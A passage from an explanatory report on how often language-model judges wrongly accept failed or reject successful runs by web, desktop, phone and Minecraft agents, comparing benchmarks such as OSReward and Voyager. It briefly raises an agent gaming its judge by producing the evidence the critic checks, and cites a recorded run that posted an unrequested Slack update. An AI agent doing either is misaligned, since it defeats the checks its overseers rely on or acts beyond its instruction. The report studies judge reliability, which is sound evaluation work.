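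GPT-5.2 made both judges stricter. On the 140 runs, the number of failures the WebVoyager judge accepted fell from about 27 to 6, and the number of successes it rejected rose from about 19 to 36. The 106 runs provide weaker evidence about false rejections because they contain only 17 successes. On those runs, false rejections rose from 2 to 3 for the WebVoyager judge and from 2 to 5 for WebJudge.

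Rosset and colleagues conclude that a stronger model brings only modest gains and that the design of the judge matters more. WebJudge's results support this, since its balanced accuracy, calculated from their error rates, fell slightly on both sets with GPT-5.2. The WebVoyager judge's balanced accuracy rose by about 7 points on one set and 13 on the other, so GPT-5.2 made it better at telling successes from failures. Neither judge's prompt was written for GPT-5.2, and a revised prompt might have changed the balance between the two kinds of error.

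### Why the original and later results differ

The WebVoyager judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in its original test but marked 60% of the failures as successes in one of the retests. Both results can be correct because they come from different runs and labels. The judge's model also changed from GPT-4V to GPT-4o.

The success rate explains part of the difference. Only 16% of the 106 runs succeeded, so the judge's overall accuracy, 48%, depended mostly on how it handled failures. If half of the runs had succeeded and its error rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 64%, which makes up less than half of the difference. With these error rates, its accuracy would reach 85.3% only if about 94% of the runs succeeded, and the kappa from the original test rules that out. The judge must therefore have accepted a much smaller share of failures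 in the original test.

WebJudge shows the same pattern. Its agreement fell from 85.7% in the original test to 64% in the retest, even though both used Online-Mind2Web tasks. The best agent in the original test succeeded 61% of the time. Even at that success rate, WebJudge's error rates from the retest would give an accuracy of only 77%.

#### Different agents

Some agents fail in ways that are harder to see. Rosset and colleagues used their own judge, the Universal Verifier, to count hallucinations, which are claims that the screenshots contradict or don't support. On Online-Mind2Web, they counted about 0.9 per run for Fara-7B and 0.4 for an agent built on GPT-5. Fara-7B also ran out of steps in only 5% of its runs on this benchmark, so the set has few unfinished runs, which are common in AgentRewardBench.

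However, it isn't clear that weaker agents mislead judges more often. When Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the reference on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's own judge accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% of the GPT-5 agent's. The reference could explain part of this difference, because the Universal Verifier rejects a sizeable share of real successes. A stronger agent has more real successes, so more of the judge's correct acceptances would count as errors.

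#### Different labels

A judge with looser rules on invented answers and side effects will accept some runs that Rosset and colleagues label as failures. The retest counts each of these runs as a false acceptance.

The annotators of the 106 runs also revised their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts. The published agreement figures imply that they first labeled about 30 runs as successes, compared with 17 in the final labels. Using the first labels would lower the older judges' false-positive rates most if both judges had accepted all 13 runs that account for the difference. In that case, the WebVoyager judge would have accepted about 40 of 76 failures (53%), and WebJudge about 23 (30%). The revision could therefore account for at most about 7 points of the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate and 10 points of WebJudge's, which leaves both rates high.

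#### An unusual sample

The 106 runs may also be unusually difficult for WebJudge to assess. It accepted about 48% of them, but only 32% of 298 runs by Fara-7B on the full Online-Mind2Web benchmark. A gap that large would be unlikely if the 106 runs were a random sample of the 298 and WebJudge had the same settings. Its false-positive rate of 40% may therefore be higher than its rate on Fara-7B's runs in general.

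### Stricter judges in late 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer models on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench, 92 of them successful. Each judge returned a probability that the run had succeeded, and 0.5 or higher counted as acceptance. Four of the judges were general-purpose language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Others were "decision models", which return probabilities in a single pass without writing text. The last row of the table shows one of these, a small open-weight model, Kev-4B.

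| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2.0% | 0.874 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3.0% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7.0% | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 8.5% | 0.907 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 21.5% | 0.887 |

The four language models accepted few failed runs as successes, but they rejected between 35% and 65% of the successful runs. In the original AgentRewardBench test, the best GPT-4o judge rejected 17% of the successful runs and accepted 13% of the failed ones. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different selections of runs.

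AUROC, the last column, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the acceptance threshold. Opus has the highest AUROC, so it ranked the runs best, even though it rejected nearly half of the successes. With a lower threshold, it would accept more successes but also more failures.

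The threshold matters just as much for Kev-4B, which had the highest F1 score for success in the test, 75.0%. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell from 88.0% to 29.3%. Whether a judge looks lenient or strict in a comparison can therefore depend on the threshold used.

The strictness may also come from the evidence the judges received. They saw only the first 12,000 characters of a shortened accessibility tree for the final page and up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step, with no screenshots. Nearly a third of the runs came from VisualWebArena, where many tasks depend on images. A judge may reasonably reject a run if it can't find proof of success in this record. The low recall is therefore weak evidence that the same models would be as strict with the full record.

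### Eleven judges on the same runs

In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic, a co-founder of the web-agent company Browser Use, had 11 models judge the same 104 finished runs by an agent built on GPT-5.5, changing only the judge model. All 11 judges accepted 48 of the runs and all 11 rejected 9. They disagreed on the remaining 47, or 45%.

The strictest judge accepted 65 runs as successful (62.5%) and the most lenient accepted 87 (83.7%), so they disagreed on at least 22 runs. One of them was wrong each time, which means at least one judge made 11 or more errors, an error rate of over 10%. Zunic had human labels for the runs but doesn't report how well each judge matched them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the strict or the lenient judges were more accurate.

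A single judge's verdicts can vary almost as much. Zunic had one judge evaluate the same agent runs four times, changing only a setting that should not have affected the result, and the reported success rate varied by 20 points. Most of that variation came from borderline runs, where a slight change in the judge's assessment flips the verdict.

In one borderline run, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website and report the number of followers listed on a top contributor's profile. The page of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges accepted the run and six rejected it. All of them had seen the same screenshots and follower count, and they disagreed only on whether a substitute space was good enough.

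## Error rates on desktop and phone tasks

Desktop runs can last a hundred steps, involve several programs and produce a saved file that doesn't appear in any screenshot. Phone runs are usually shorter. Researchers have compared judges' verdicts with human labels on both and found that judges accepted many failed runs, though some judges erred mainly by rejecting successful ones.

### How 27 judges erred on the same runs

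The widest comparison is OSReward, for which Sun and colleagues collected 440 successful and 579 failed runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. The agents used Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. The researchers ran new tasks instead of reusing old benchmark runs, partly because the labels on old runs often come from faulty scripted checks.

All 27 judges received the instruction, the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots. Each gave its verdict in one request, without tools. The table lists six of them from strict to lenient.

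| Judge | Recall (successes accepted) | Fail recall (failures rejected) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 69.4% |

Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 close behind at 89.5% each. The margin of error with 1,019 runs is about two percentage points either way, which is too large to rank the three. Sun and colleagues use about 90% as the working standard for a judge that supplies training rewards, and no model reached it under these conditions.

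Most of the judges leaned towards acceptance. On average, the 27 judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Sun and colleagues report that false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one across the judges, and about two to one among the strongest. The published recalls imply a higher ratio of about 4.5 to one across all 27, so the three-to-one figure may cover only some of the judges.

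These ratios also depend on the mix of failed and successful runs. Opus 4.8 made about 64 false acceptances (11% of the failures) and 39 false rejections (9% of the successes), so it was only slightly lenient.

GPT-5.2 accepted about 45 failures and rejected about 119 successes, so false acceptances of every kind made up only 28% of its errors. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that accepting an incomplete task was the leading error of every judge, at no less than 48% of its mistakes.

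### The hard subset

Nearly all the difference between good and mediocre judges comes from a minority of runs. Sun and colleagues selected 284 of them, 86 successes and 198 failures, as a hard subset. They drew candidates mostly from runs on which the three annotators disagreed, and they raised the share of failures to about 70% to test whether judges wrongly accept failed runs that look complete.

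The average judge scored 52% on this subset. Opus 4.8 did best with 69.7%, no more than a judge would score by rejecting every run. Opus accepted most of the successful runs, 60 in all, but it also accepted 60 failed runs, so only half of its acceptances were correct.

Subtracting the hard runs from the full set shows how the same judges handled the other 381 failures.

| Judge | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures accepted | Other failures accepted (calculated) |
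|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 23% | about 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 35% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 30% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 83% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99% | 98% | 30% |

Outside the hard subset, GPT-4o and Opus 4.8 were both correct about 97% of the time. On the full set, GPT-4o was almost nine percentage points less accurate than Opus 4.8 because it judged most of the failures in the hard subset to be successes.

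A judge's false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on the share of hard failures in the test set. In OSReward the share is about a third, and GPT-4o accepted 31% of all failures. If the share were a tenth and GPT-4o accepted each kind of failure at the same rate as before, its false-positive rate would be about 12%. An agent that often stops after nearly finishing a task could raise the rate well above 31%.

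GPT-5.2 had a low false-positive rate on the hard runs because it rejected most of them, whether they had succeeded or failed. It accepted 23% of the failures and 30% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy was 53.8%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

#### What the annotators' disagreement implies

When the three annotators split on a run, at most two of them could match the final label, so an individual annotator matched it at most two-thirds of the time on average. A judge that scores about 70% on such runs may therefore be no worse than one trained person reading the run once. The comparison is rough because the hard subset also contains some runs on which the annotators agreed.

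The disagreement also makes the labels less certain. Two readers can disagree because one missed an error or because they understood the instruction differently. When senior reviewers re-examined the candidates, they returned 89 to the full set, some because the disagreement did not reflect real difficulty. This removed some doubtful cases, but the remaining labels still depend on close judgments. A few wrong labels could change the ranking of judges that are only two or three points apart.

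The hard-subset scores are useful for finding out which failures a judge misses, but they also do not estimate how often it will err in ordinary use.

### Platforms, failure types and long runs

On the hard subset, the judges did worst on Windows runs and best on phone runs. Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the scripted checks of three existing benchmarks and found a similar pattern. The best judges' agreement with the checks approached 90% on AndroidWorld, came within about six points of that level on WebArena, and fell well short of it on OSWorld, which uses desktop tasks.

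The kind of failure matters as well. Annotators had tagged each failed run with one or more causes:

- A reasoning or planning error, such as stopping too early or breaking the task down wrongly.
- A perception error, such as misreading text on the screen.
- An action error, such as clicking in the wrong place despite a sound plan.
- A memory error, such as forgetting information from an earlier step.

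Reasoning and planning errors appeared in 86% of the failed runs, and judges caught them more easily than perception or action errors. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent's faulty plan is visible in the text it writes. A perception error may leave no trace there. In one run, the agent reached the right Yahoo Finance page for Nvidia's shares but misread the figure for beta, a measure of how much a share price moves with the market. A judge has to read the number on the screenshot to catch this error.

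Long desktop runs are even harder to judge. When Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges on OSWorld, accuracy against the scripted checks fell from 76% on shorter runs to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and what the paper calls the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. In 88% of all disagreements with the checks, the judge accepted a run that the checks had failed.

These numbers are consistent only if that rate is the share of all runs that the judges falsely accepted. In that case, the judges must have accepted more than 37% of the failed long runs. Some of these disagreements may again come from errors in OSWorld's checks.

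### How the prompt changes the balance of errors

Changing the prompt can make a lenient judge strict without making it more accurate. The evidence comes from *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team of seven open-weight models on 139 successful and 133 failed OSWorld runs. People labelled the runs, counting harmful side effects as failures. The team excluded runs of 25 or more steps, as well as tasks that no agent or nearly every agent could solve.

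The team's main measures were precision and negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of rejected runs that really failed:

NPV = TN / (TN + FN)

Precision is the share of a judge's acceptances that are correct, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of its rejections that are correct. Both matter in reinforcement learning, where both high-reward and low-reward runs change the agent.

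The researchers used two published prompts. With the looser one, the judge has to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the run succeeded. With the stricter one, the judge also has to identify any redundant steps, the first error and what the agent should have done instead.

| Judge and prompt | Precision | NPV | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, looser | 76.8% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 29% |
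| GLM-4.5V, stricter | 82.9% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looser | 70.0% | 72.1% | 75.5% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, stricter | 78.6% | 74.5% | 74.1% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, looser | 70.9% | 76.1% | 80.6% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, stricter | 80.0% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looser | 60.8% | 65.0% | 74.8% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stricter | 63.1% | 57.1% | 50.4% | 31% |

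GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt had the highest precision of any single judge. Compared with the looser prompt, the stricter one reduced false acceptances from about 39 to about 22 but increased false rejections from about 10 to about 32. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0% to 80.1%.

The stricter judge still missed visible errors. GLM-4.5V accepted a run in which the agent had to strike through a line of text but left out the last few characters. It also rejected a run in which the agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator. Its reasoning first identified the setting as correct, then concluded that the run had failed.

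NPV, like precision, depends on the agent's success rate. The figures in the table are for a set in which about half of the runs succeeded. If GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt kept the same error rates but graded an agent that succeeds one time in ten, its NPV would rise from 78% to 97%, because most rejected runs would be failures anyway, and its precision would fall from 83% to 34%.

### Simple and elaborate judges on phone tasks

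On phone tasks, adding components around the model brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges on MobileJudgeBench, pairing each of six methods with each of five models. The benchmark contains 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks in 59 apps, and 492 of the runs succeeded.

The researchers adapted five methods from published benchmarks and designed the sixth themselves. Their simple judge reads the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, reduced in size. They prompt it to give a verdict that is neither too strict nor too lenient. The table gives the accuracy of each combination.

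| Method | Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena | Mainly text: actions and screen elements | 87.7% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and screen elements | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
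| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 89.8% | 90.6% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements and a step summary | 89.3% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Simple judge | Actions and sampled screenshots | 90.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 84.9% |

The simple judge had the highest accuracy with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best method with the other two. Wang and colleagues compared it with each published method on each model. It was significantly more accurate in 15 of the 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none.

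The simple judge also used fewer tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes). With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 per run, compared with 21,900 for the SPA-Bench method and 70,700 for WebJudge, the multi-step web judge. WebJudge reached 87.6% with the same model, three points below the simple judge. The small WebJudge-7B model, making the whole judgment by itself, reached 76.3%, below all 30 main judges.

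The comparison is not entirely fair to the published methods. SPA-Bench normally first checks the final screen for items that people specified in advance for each task. Wang and colleagues had to leave this step out because other benchmarks' tasks have no such lists. Their results show that the parts of an elaborate method that can be reused elsewhere may add little on new tasks, but not that the complete method is worse on the tasks it was made for.

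Whether the method or the model matters more depends on which methods are compared. Across the full table, the choice of method explains 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explains 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which did worst, method explains 11% and model 49%. Someone who already has a reasonable method would therefore probably gain more from a better model than from a better method.

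### Strict and lenient models

On the same phone runs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the SPA-Bench method accepted about 40% of the failed runs and rejected 2% of the successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same instructions and screenshots, accepted about 8% of the failed runs but rejected 22% of the successful ones.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that the methods shared. They counted a run as a shared error if at least four of the five published methods misjudged it when using the same model.

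| Model | Shared errors | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 71 | 7 |

Judges accepted a run in which an agent, asked to find the nearest parking lot, opened a parking lot without establishing that it was the nearest. They also wrongly rejected a run in which the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, because they looked for the folder in the final screenshot and did not find it.

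The two models' false acceptances overlap heavily. Of the 18 failed runs that GPT-5-mini accepted under nearly every method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B also accepted 17. These runs seem to mislead judges in general, or else their labels are debatable. The false rejections overlap much less, with five in common.

GPT-5-mini can also be lenient. With the simple judge, which Wang and colleagues left out of this analysis, it made about 62 false acceptances and 24 false rejections on the same runs. On OSReward, it accepted 20% of failures and rejected 6% of successes. The methods probably explain much of its strictness in the shared errors, since three of the five had recalls of only 62% to 75% with this model.

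Gemini 3 Flash's error rates varied even more between tests. On OSReward, it accepted 20% of failures and rejected 3% of successes. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it as a plain single-request judge on three other sets of runs and compared its verdicts with scripted checks. The third set, ScienceBoard, consists of tasks in scientific desktop software.

| Runs from | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
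|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 78.4% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 73.4% |
| ScienceBoard (desktop) | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 71.6% |

Here the judge rejected 25% to 40% of the successes, possibly because a script can confirm a saved file or setting that never appeared on the screen. A judge without that evidence may reject the run, which the comparison counts as an error. The agents, tasks and labels also differ from those in OSReward, so the figures can't be attributed to any one cause.

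Precision was lowest on ScienceBoard mainly because success was rarer there. The published rates imply that the agent succeeded on about 24% of the ScienceBoard tasks, compared with 44% on OSWorld. A judge that rejected every ScienceBoard run would have been right about 76% of the time, more often than Gemini 3 Flash was.

### Newer models on long desktop tasks

AgentHorizon, published in October 2026, tests several models from the spring of 2026 on long recordings of desktop work. Lù and colleagues asked people to write two closely related instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Each recording serves as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. The failures look like competent, finished work because the person did complete a task, just not the requested one.

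The hard part of the benchmark has 227 successes and 301 failures. The researchers collected 24 verdicts on each item from three open-weight models and included the item in this part if at most 18 were right. Some judges received an item's whole record in one request, while others could search it with tools and open screenshots as needed.

| Judge | Access to the record | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Balanced accuracy |
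|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 10.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 10.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 24.6% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One request | 56.4% | 19.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | One request | 93.8% | 38.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | One request | 85.9% | 52.8% | 66.5% |

The two best judges with tools were strict, accepting about a tenth of the failures but rejecting more than a quarter of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B had almost the same balanced accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro but made nearly the opposite errors. GPT-5.5 had been fairly balanced on OSReward, rejecting 8% of successes and accepting 12% of failures.

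Opus 4.7 erred in both directions. It accepted a run that met the user's request but also posted an update to a company-wide Slack channel, which the instruction had not asked for. It rejected another run, judging that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder, although the reference label was success.

On the easier part of AgentHorizon, balanced accuracy with tools was 94.6% for Opus 4.7, 92.6% for GPT-5.5 and 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in OSReward, the benchmark's difficulty comes largely from how the researchers selected the hard items.

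The failures in AgentHorizon also differ from those of real agents. The recordings come from people, so they contain no crashes, endless loops, or final claims by an agent that it has finished. The error rates are good evidence of how well a judge notices a missed requirement, but weaker evidence of how well it would judge a typical agent's failures.

*CUA-Universe* has the lowest false-positive rate on desktop runs. Its published figures for precision, rejected successes and overall agreement are consistent only if the judge accepted slightly more than half of all runs. That implies the judge accepted about 1% of the failures and rejected between 4% and 5% of the successes. People checked 480 of the accepted runs and found five errors, all of them partial successes.

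The annotators did not see the judge's scores, so their labels are stronger evidence than labels revised after seeing a verdict. However, the result covers one judge and 16 applications, in the environment that uses that judge. It is also unknown what share of the failures it judged resembled OSReward's hard ones. On OSReward's other failures, several ordinary judges also had false-positive rates of 1% or 2%.

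## Error rates in games and simulated worlds

Researchers have used language models to judge game-playing agents since at least 2023, but they have seldom measured how often those judges are wrong. Of the few comparisons with human judgments, one covers yes-or-no verdicts, another covers which of two runs is better, and a third covers how many milestones an agent reached. None gives separate false-positive and false-negative rates.

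### Voyager's critic

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, a game of gathering materials, making tools and building, by writing short programs. When a GPT-4 judge, which they call the critic, decides that a task is done, the program enters a library of skills that later programs can reuse. Each task goes through the same loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, and writes a program for it with the help of five related skills from the library.
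2. The game runs the program and returns any code errors, along with messages such as "I need 2 more planks".
3. The critic reads the agent's final state and returns its reasoning, a verdict and, after a failure, advice on what to do next.
4. If the critic accepts, the program enters the library. If it rejects, GPT-4 revises the program. After four rounds without an acceptance, the agent moves on to another task and may return to this one later.

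The critic receives only text, which lists the agent's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, the nearby blocks, the contents of known chests, the task and some general hints about it. Its prompt also contains worked examples. In one, the task is to mine three logs and the inventory holds two oak and two spruce logs, so the right verdict is success. In another, the agent has the materials for a wooden pickaxe but no pickaxe, so the critic rejects the run and gives the recipe.

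Some of the examples have the critic rely on indirect evidence. Rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it ate. The critic isn't given the program, the agent's actions or the inventory from before the attempt, so it can't distinguish flesh collected in this attempt from flesh collected earlier. A program that did nothing useful could therefore pass if the agent already had the right item. Retries make this more likely, because materials gathered in a rejected attempt carry over to the next.

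Wang, Xie and colleagues also kept hard cases away from the critic. They told GPT-4 not to propose tasks that require looking at the screen, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given shape, and ruled out building, planting and trading tasks. The critic's accuracy in Voyager would therefore be weak evidence of how well it judges those tasks.

#### The test without self-verification

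Removing the critic reduced the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%. Removing either of the other two kinds of feedback, game messages or code errors, caused a smaller drop.

The result is good evidence that the critic was useful, but it doesn't measure the critic's accuracy. Without the critic, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even if its first program worked. At that rate, it could have attempted at most 40 tasks in the 160 rounds of the main experiment. The full agent could finish a task after one round, and it found 63 different items. Some of the 73% drop probably comes from the wasted rounds, and some from the loss of the critic's advice. A critic that made many mistakes could still have saved rounds and given useful advice.

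A critic also wasn't enough to make a weak agent effective. The researchers added their critic to Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model reflects on its failures, and the resulting agent collected five items in each of three trials. AutoGPT, which had no critic and counted a subgoal as complete if its code ran without errors, collected between 11 and 25. The agents differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much either method of judging completion helped.

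Wang, Xie and colleagues tested Voyager's retrieval of skills from its library on 309 samples, but they report no comparison of its critic's verdicts with human labels. They say only that the critic sometimes fails, for example by not recognising string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a false rejection makes the agent try again. A false acceptance has a more lasting effect because it adds a faulty program to the library.

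### How retries multiply false acceptances

A loop that stops at the first acceptance gives the critic several chances to make a mistake. Voyager's real error rates are unknown, so this illustration assumes that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and that the critic has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so a rejection changes neither the agent's chance of success nor the critic's chance of error.

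Each attempt then has three possible results:

- The critic accepts a real success: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- The critic accepts a failure: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The critic rejects the attempt: 1 − 0.18 − 0.24 = 0.58.

Of the programs the critic accepts, 57% (0.24 / 0.42) are false skills. This share is one minus precision, from the base-rate formula given earlier.

The agent makes a second attempt only after a rejection, so the second attempt adds 0.58 × 0.24 to the probability of a false skill, the third adds 0.58² × 0.24, and so on. With up to k attempts, the probability that a task ends in a false skill is

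0.24 × (1 − 0.58ᵏ) / (1 − 0.58)

The formula for a correct skill is the same with 0.18 in place of 0.24.

| Attempts allowed | Task ends in a correct skill | Task ends in a false skill | No skill | False share of accepted skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 58% | 57% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 57% |
| 3 | 34% | 46% | 20% | 57% |
| 4 | 38% | 51% | 11% | 57% |

The share of skills in the library that are false stays the same, because each attempt produces false and correct skills in the same ratio. But the share of tasks that end in a false skill more than doubles, from 24% to about 51%, which the library's precision alone doesn't show.

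False acceptances also prevent the agent from producing some correct skills, because it stops trying once the critic accepts an attempt. With the same recall but no false acceptances, four attempts would produce a correct skill for 55% of tasks instead of 38%.

#### When attempts are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption because some tasks are much harder than others, and a critic that misreads the evidence for a task once may misread it again. Voyager also ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, so the critic would usually return the same verdict on the same final state. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with four attempts allowed and the same first-attempt rates.

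| Assumption | Correct skill | False skill | No skill | False share of accepted skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 38% | 51% | 11% | 57% |
| The critic accepts every failure on 30% of tasks and no failure on the rest | 44% | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| The agent always succeeds on 20% of tasks and never on the rest | 20% | 61% | 19% | 75% |
| The critic's advice raises the success rate to 50% after the first attempt | 59% | 38% | 4% | 39% |

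If the critic's errors depend on the task, retries add almost no false skills. On tasks where the critic can be fooled, it accepts the first failed attempt, and on other tasks it rejects failures until the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts. When the agent's failures are correlated, retries add more false skills, because the critic judges repeated attempts at tasks the agent can't do and may wrongly accept any of them.

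Good advice from the critic lowers the share of accepted attempts that actually failed, because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed. It could also raise the false-positive rate if the agent learns to produce the evidence the critic looks for. Voyager's instructions to the model that writes the programs mention that the completeness check uses the final inventory. This is reasonable guidance for a crafting task, but it also shows the agent what evidence will pass the check.

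### What a program can read and what it can't

Games can be easier to judge than websites because a program can often read the result directly. *STEVE-1* (2023), which introduced a Minecraft agent that follows text instructions, measured the agent's travel distance and collected items from the game's internal state. These measurements leave little need for a language model to judge a task such as collecting wood.

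Commercial games usually hide their true state. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. The team could check the true state only in research environments, such as a simulated playroom or a version of Minecraft built for experiments. In commercial games, the team's programs looked for text on the screen, such as a message that the player had picked something up. The team later tightened some of these checks to require the text to stay visible for several seconds. This favours agents that stop when they have finished over agents that trigger the message in passing.

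In games with fixed levels, a benchmark can measure progress without a language model. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) takes images of level endings from video walkthroughs, uses them as checkpoints, and compares each frame of the agent's play with them. If a frame is close enough to one of these images, the agent gets credit for reaching that checkpoint. Progress between checkpoints doesn't count, so an agent can score 0% after playing part of the first level.

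Open-ended goals are harder to judge. A program can count the blocks in a Minecraft house but can't easily decide whether they form a house, let alone a good one. In *BEDD* (2023), a collection of Minecraft runs on loosely defined tasks, people with at least five hours of experience in the game watched two videos and chose the player who did the task better. Because raters don't always agree, the SIMA Team collected five ratings per video for tasks that no program could check. When Wang, Xie and colleagues had Voyager build a house and a portal, a person replaced GPT-4 as the critic because GPT-4 couldn't see the structures.

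Judges can also miss brief events. A message may appear for a second, or an enemy may die and vanish, without leaving a trace in the final screen. A judge that looks at every thirtieth frame can miss anything that lasts fewer than 30 frames. Giving a model more frames doesn't always help. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) tested models on 5,500 frames from Trackmania, a racing game, by asking yes-or-no questions about each moment. F1 fell as the sequences of frames grew longer, probably because the right answer could change within a sequence. The questions were about events in single frames, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging whole tasks.

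### Comparisons with people

The main comparisons used judges built on models released between 2022 and early 2025. Newer models may well do better, but confirming this would require a new test.

#### A simulated playroom

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained a judge for agents in a simulated house with toys and furniture. The tasks were requests that people had made in the game, such as bringing a book from the living room. The judge was Flamingo, a model that takes images and text as input. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 547,000 runs for which human raters had marked whether and when the agent succeeded.

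The researchers cut each run into clips of about seven seconds and had the judge classify whether the agent had succeeded in each one. They counted a run as a success if the judge marked any of its clips as successful. They compared this judge with one designed specifically for the environment.

| Test set | Fine-tuned Flamingo, balanced accuracy | Specialised judge, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
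| New runs of familiar tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| New agents on familiar tasks | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New agents on new tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |

Individual people scored about 88%, because raters disagree with one another. On familiar tasks, Flamingo was within about five points of a human rater, even when judging new agents. On new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles, it was only somewhat better than guessing. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo was close to chance.

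Du and colleagues do not publish separate false-positive and false-negative rates for the playroom, but the sum of the two can be calculated from balanced accuracy. At a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, the rates add up to 33 percentage points, so neither can exceed 33%. At 59.3%, they add up to 81 points. If a judge with 59.3% balanced accuracy had the same error rates for two agents, it would shrink a true gap of 10 points between them to about 2 points, according to the formula from Collot and colleagues.

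Accepting a run because one of its clips was accepted creates the same problem as retries. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of clips from failed runs, and its errors are independent, it will accept 14% of failed runs with three clips and 40% of those with ten. The training runs averaged only 2.6 clips, which limits the effect here. For tasks that a program couldn't check, *STEVE-1* similarly used the moment when the video best matched the instruction, so a long run was more likely to produce a good match by accident.

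#### Minecraft

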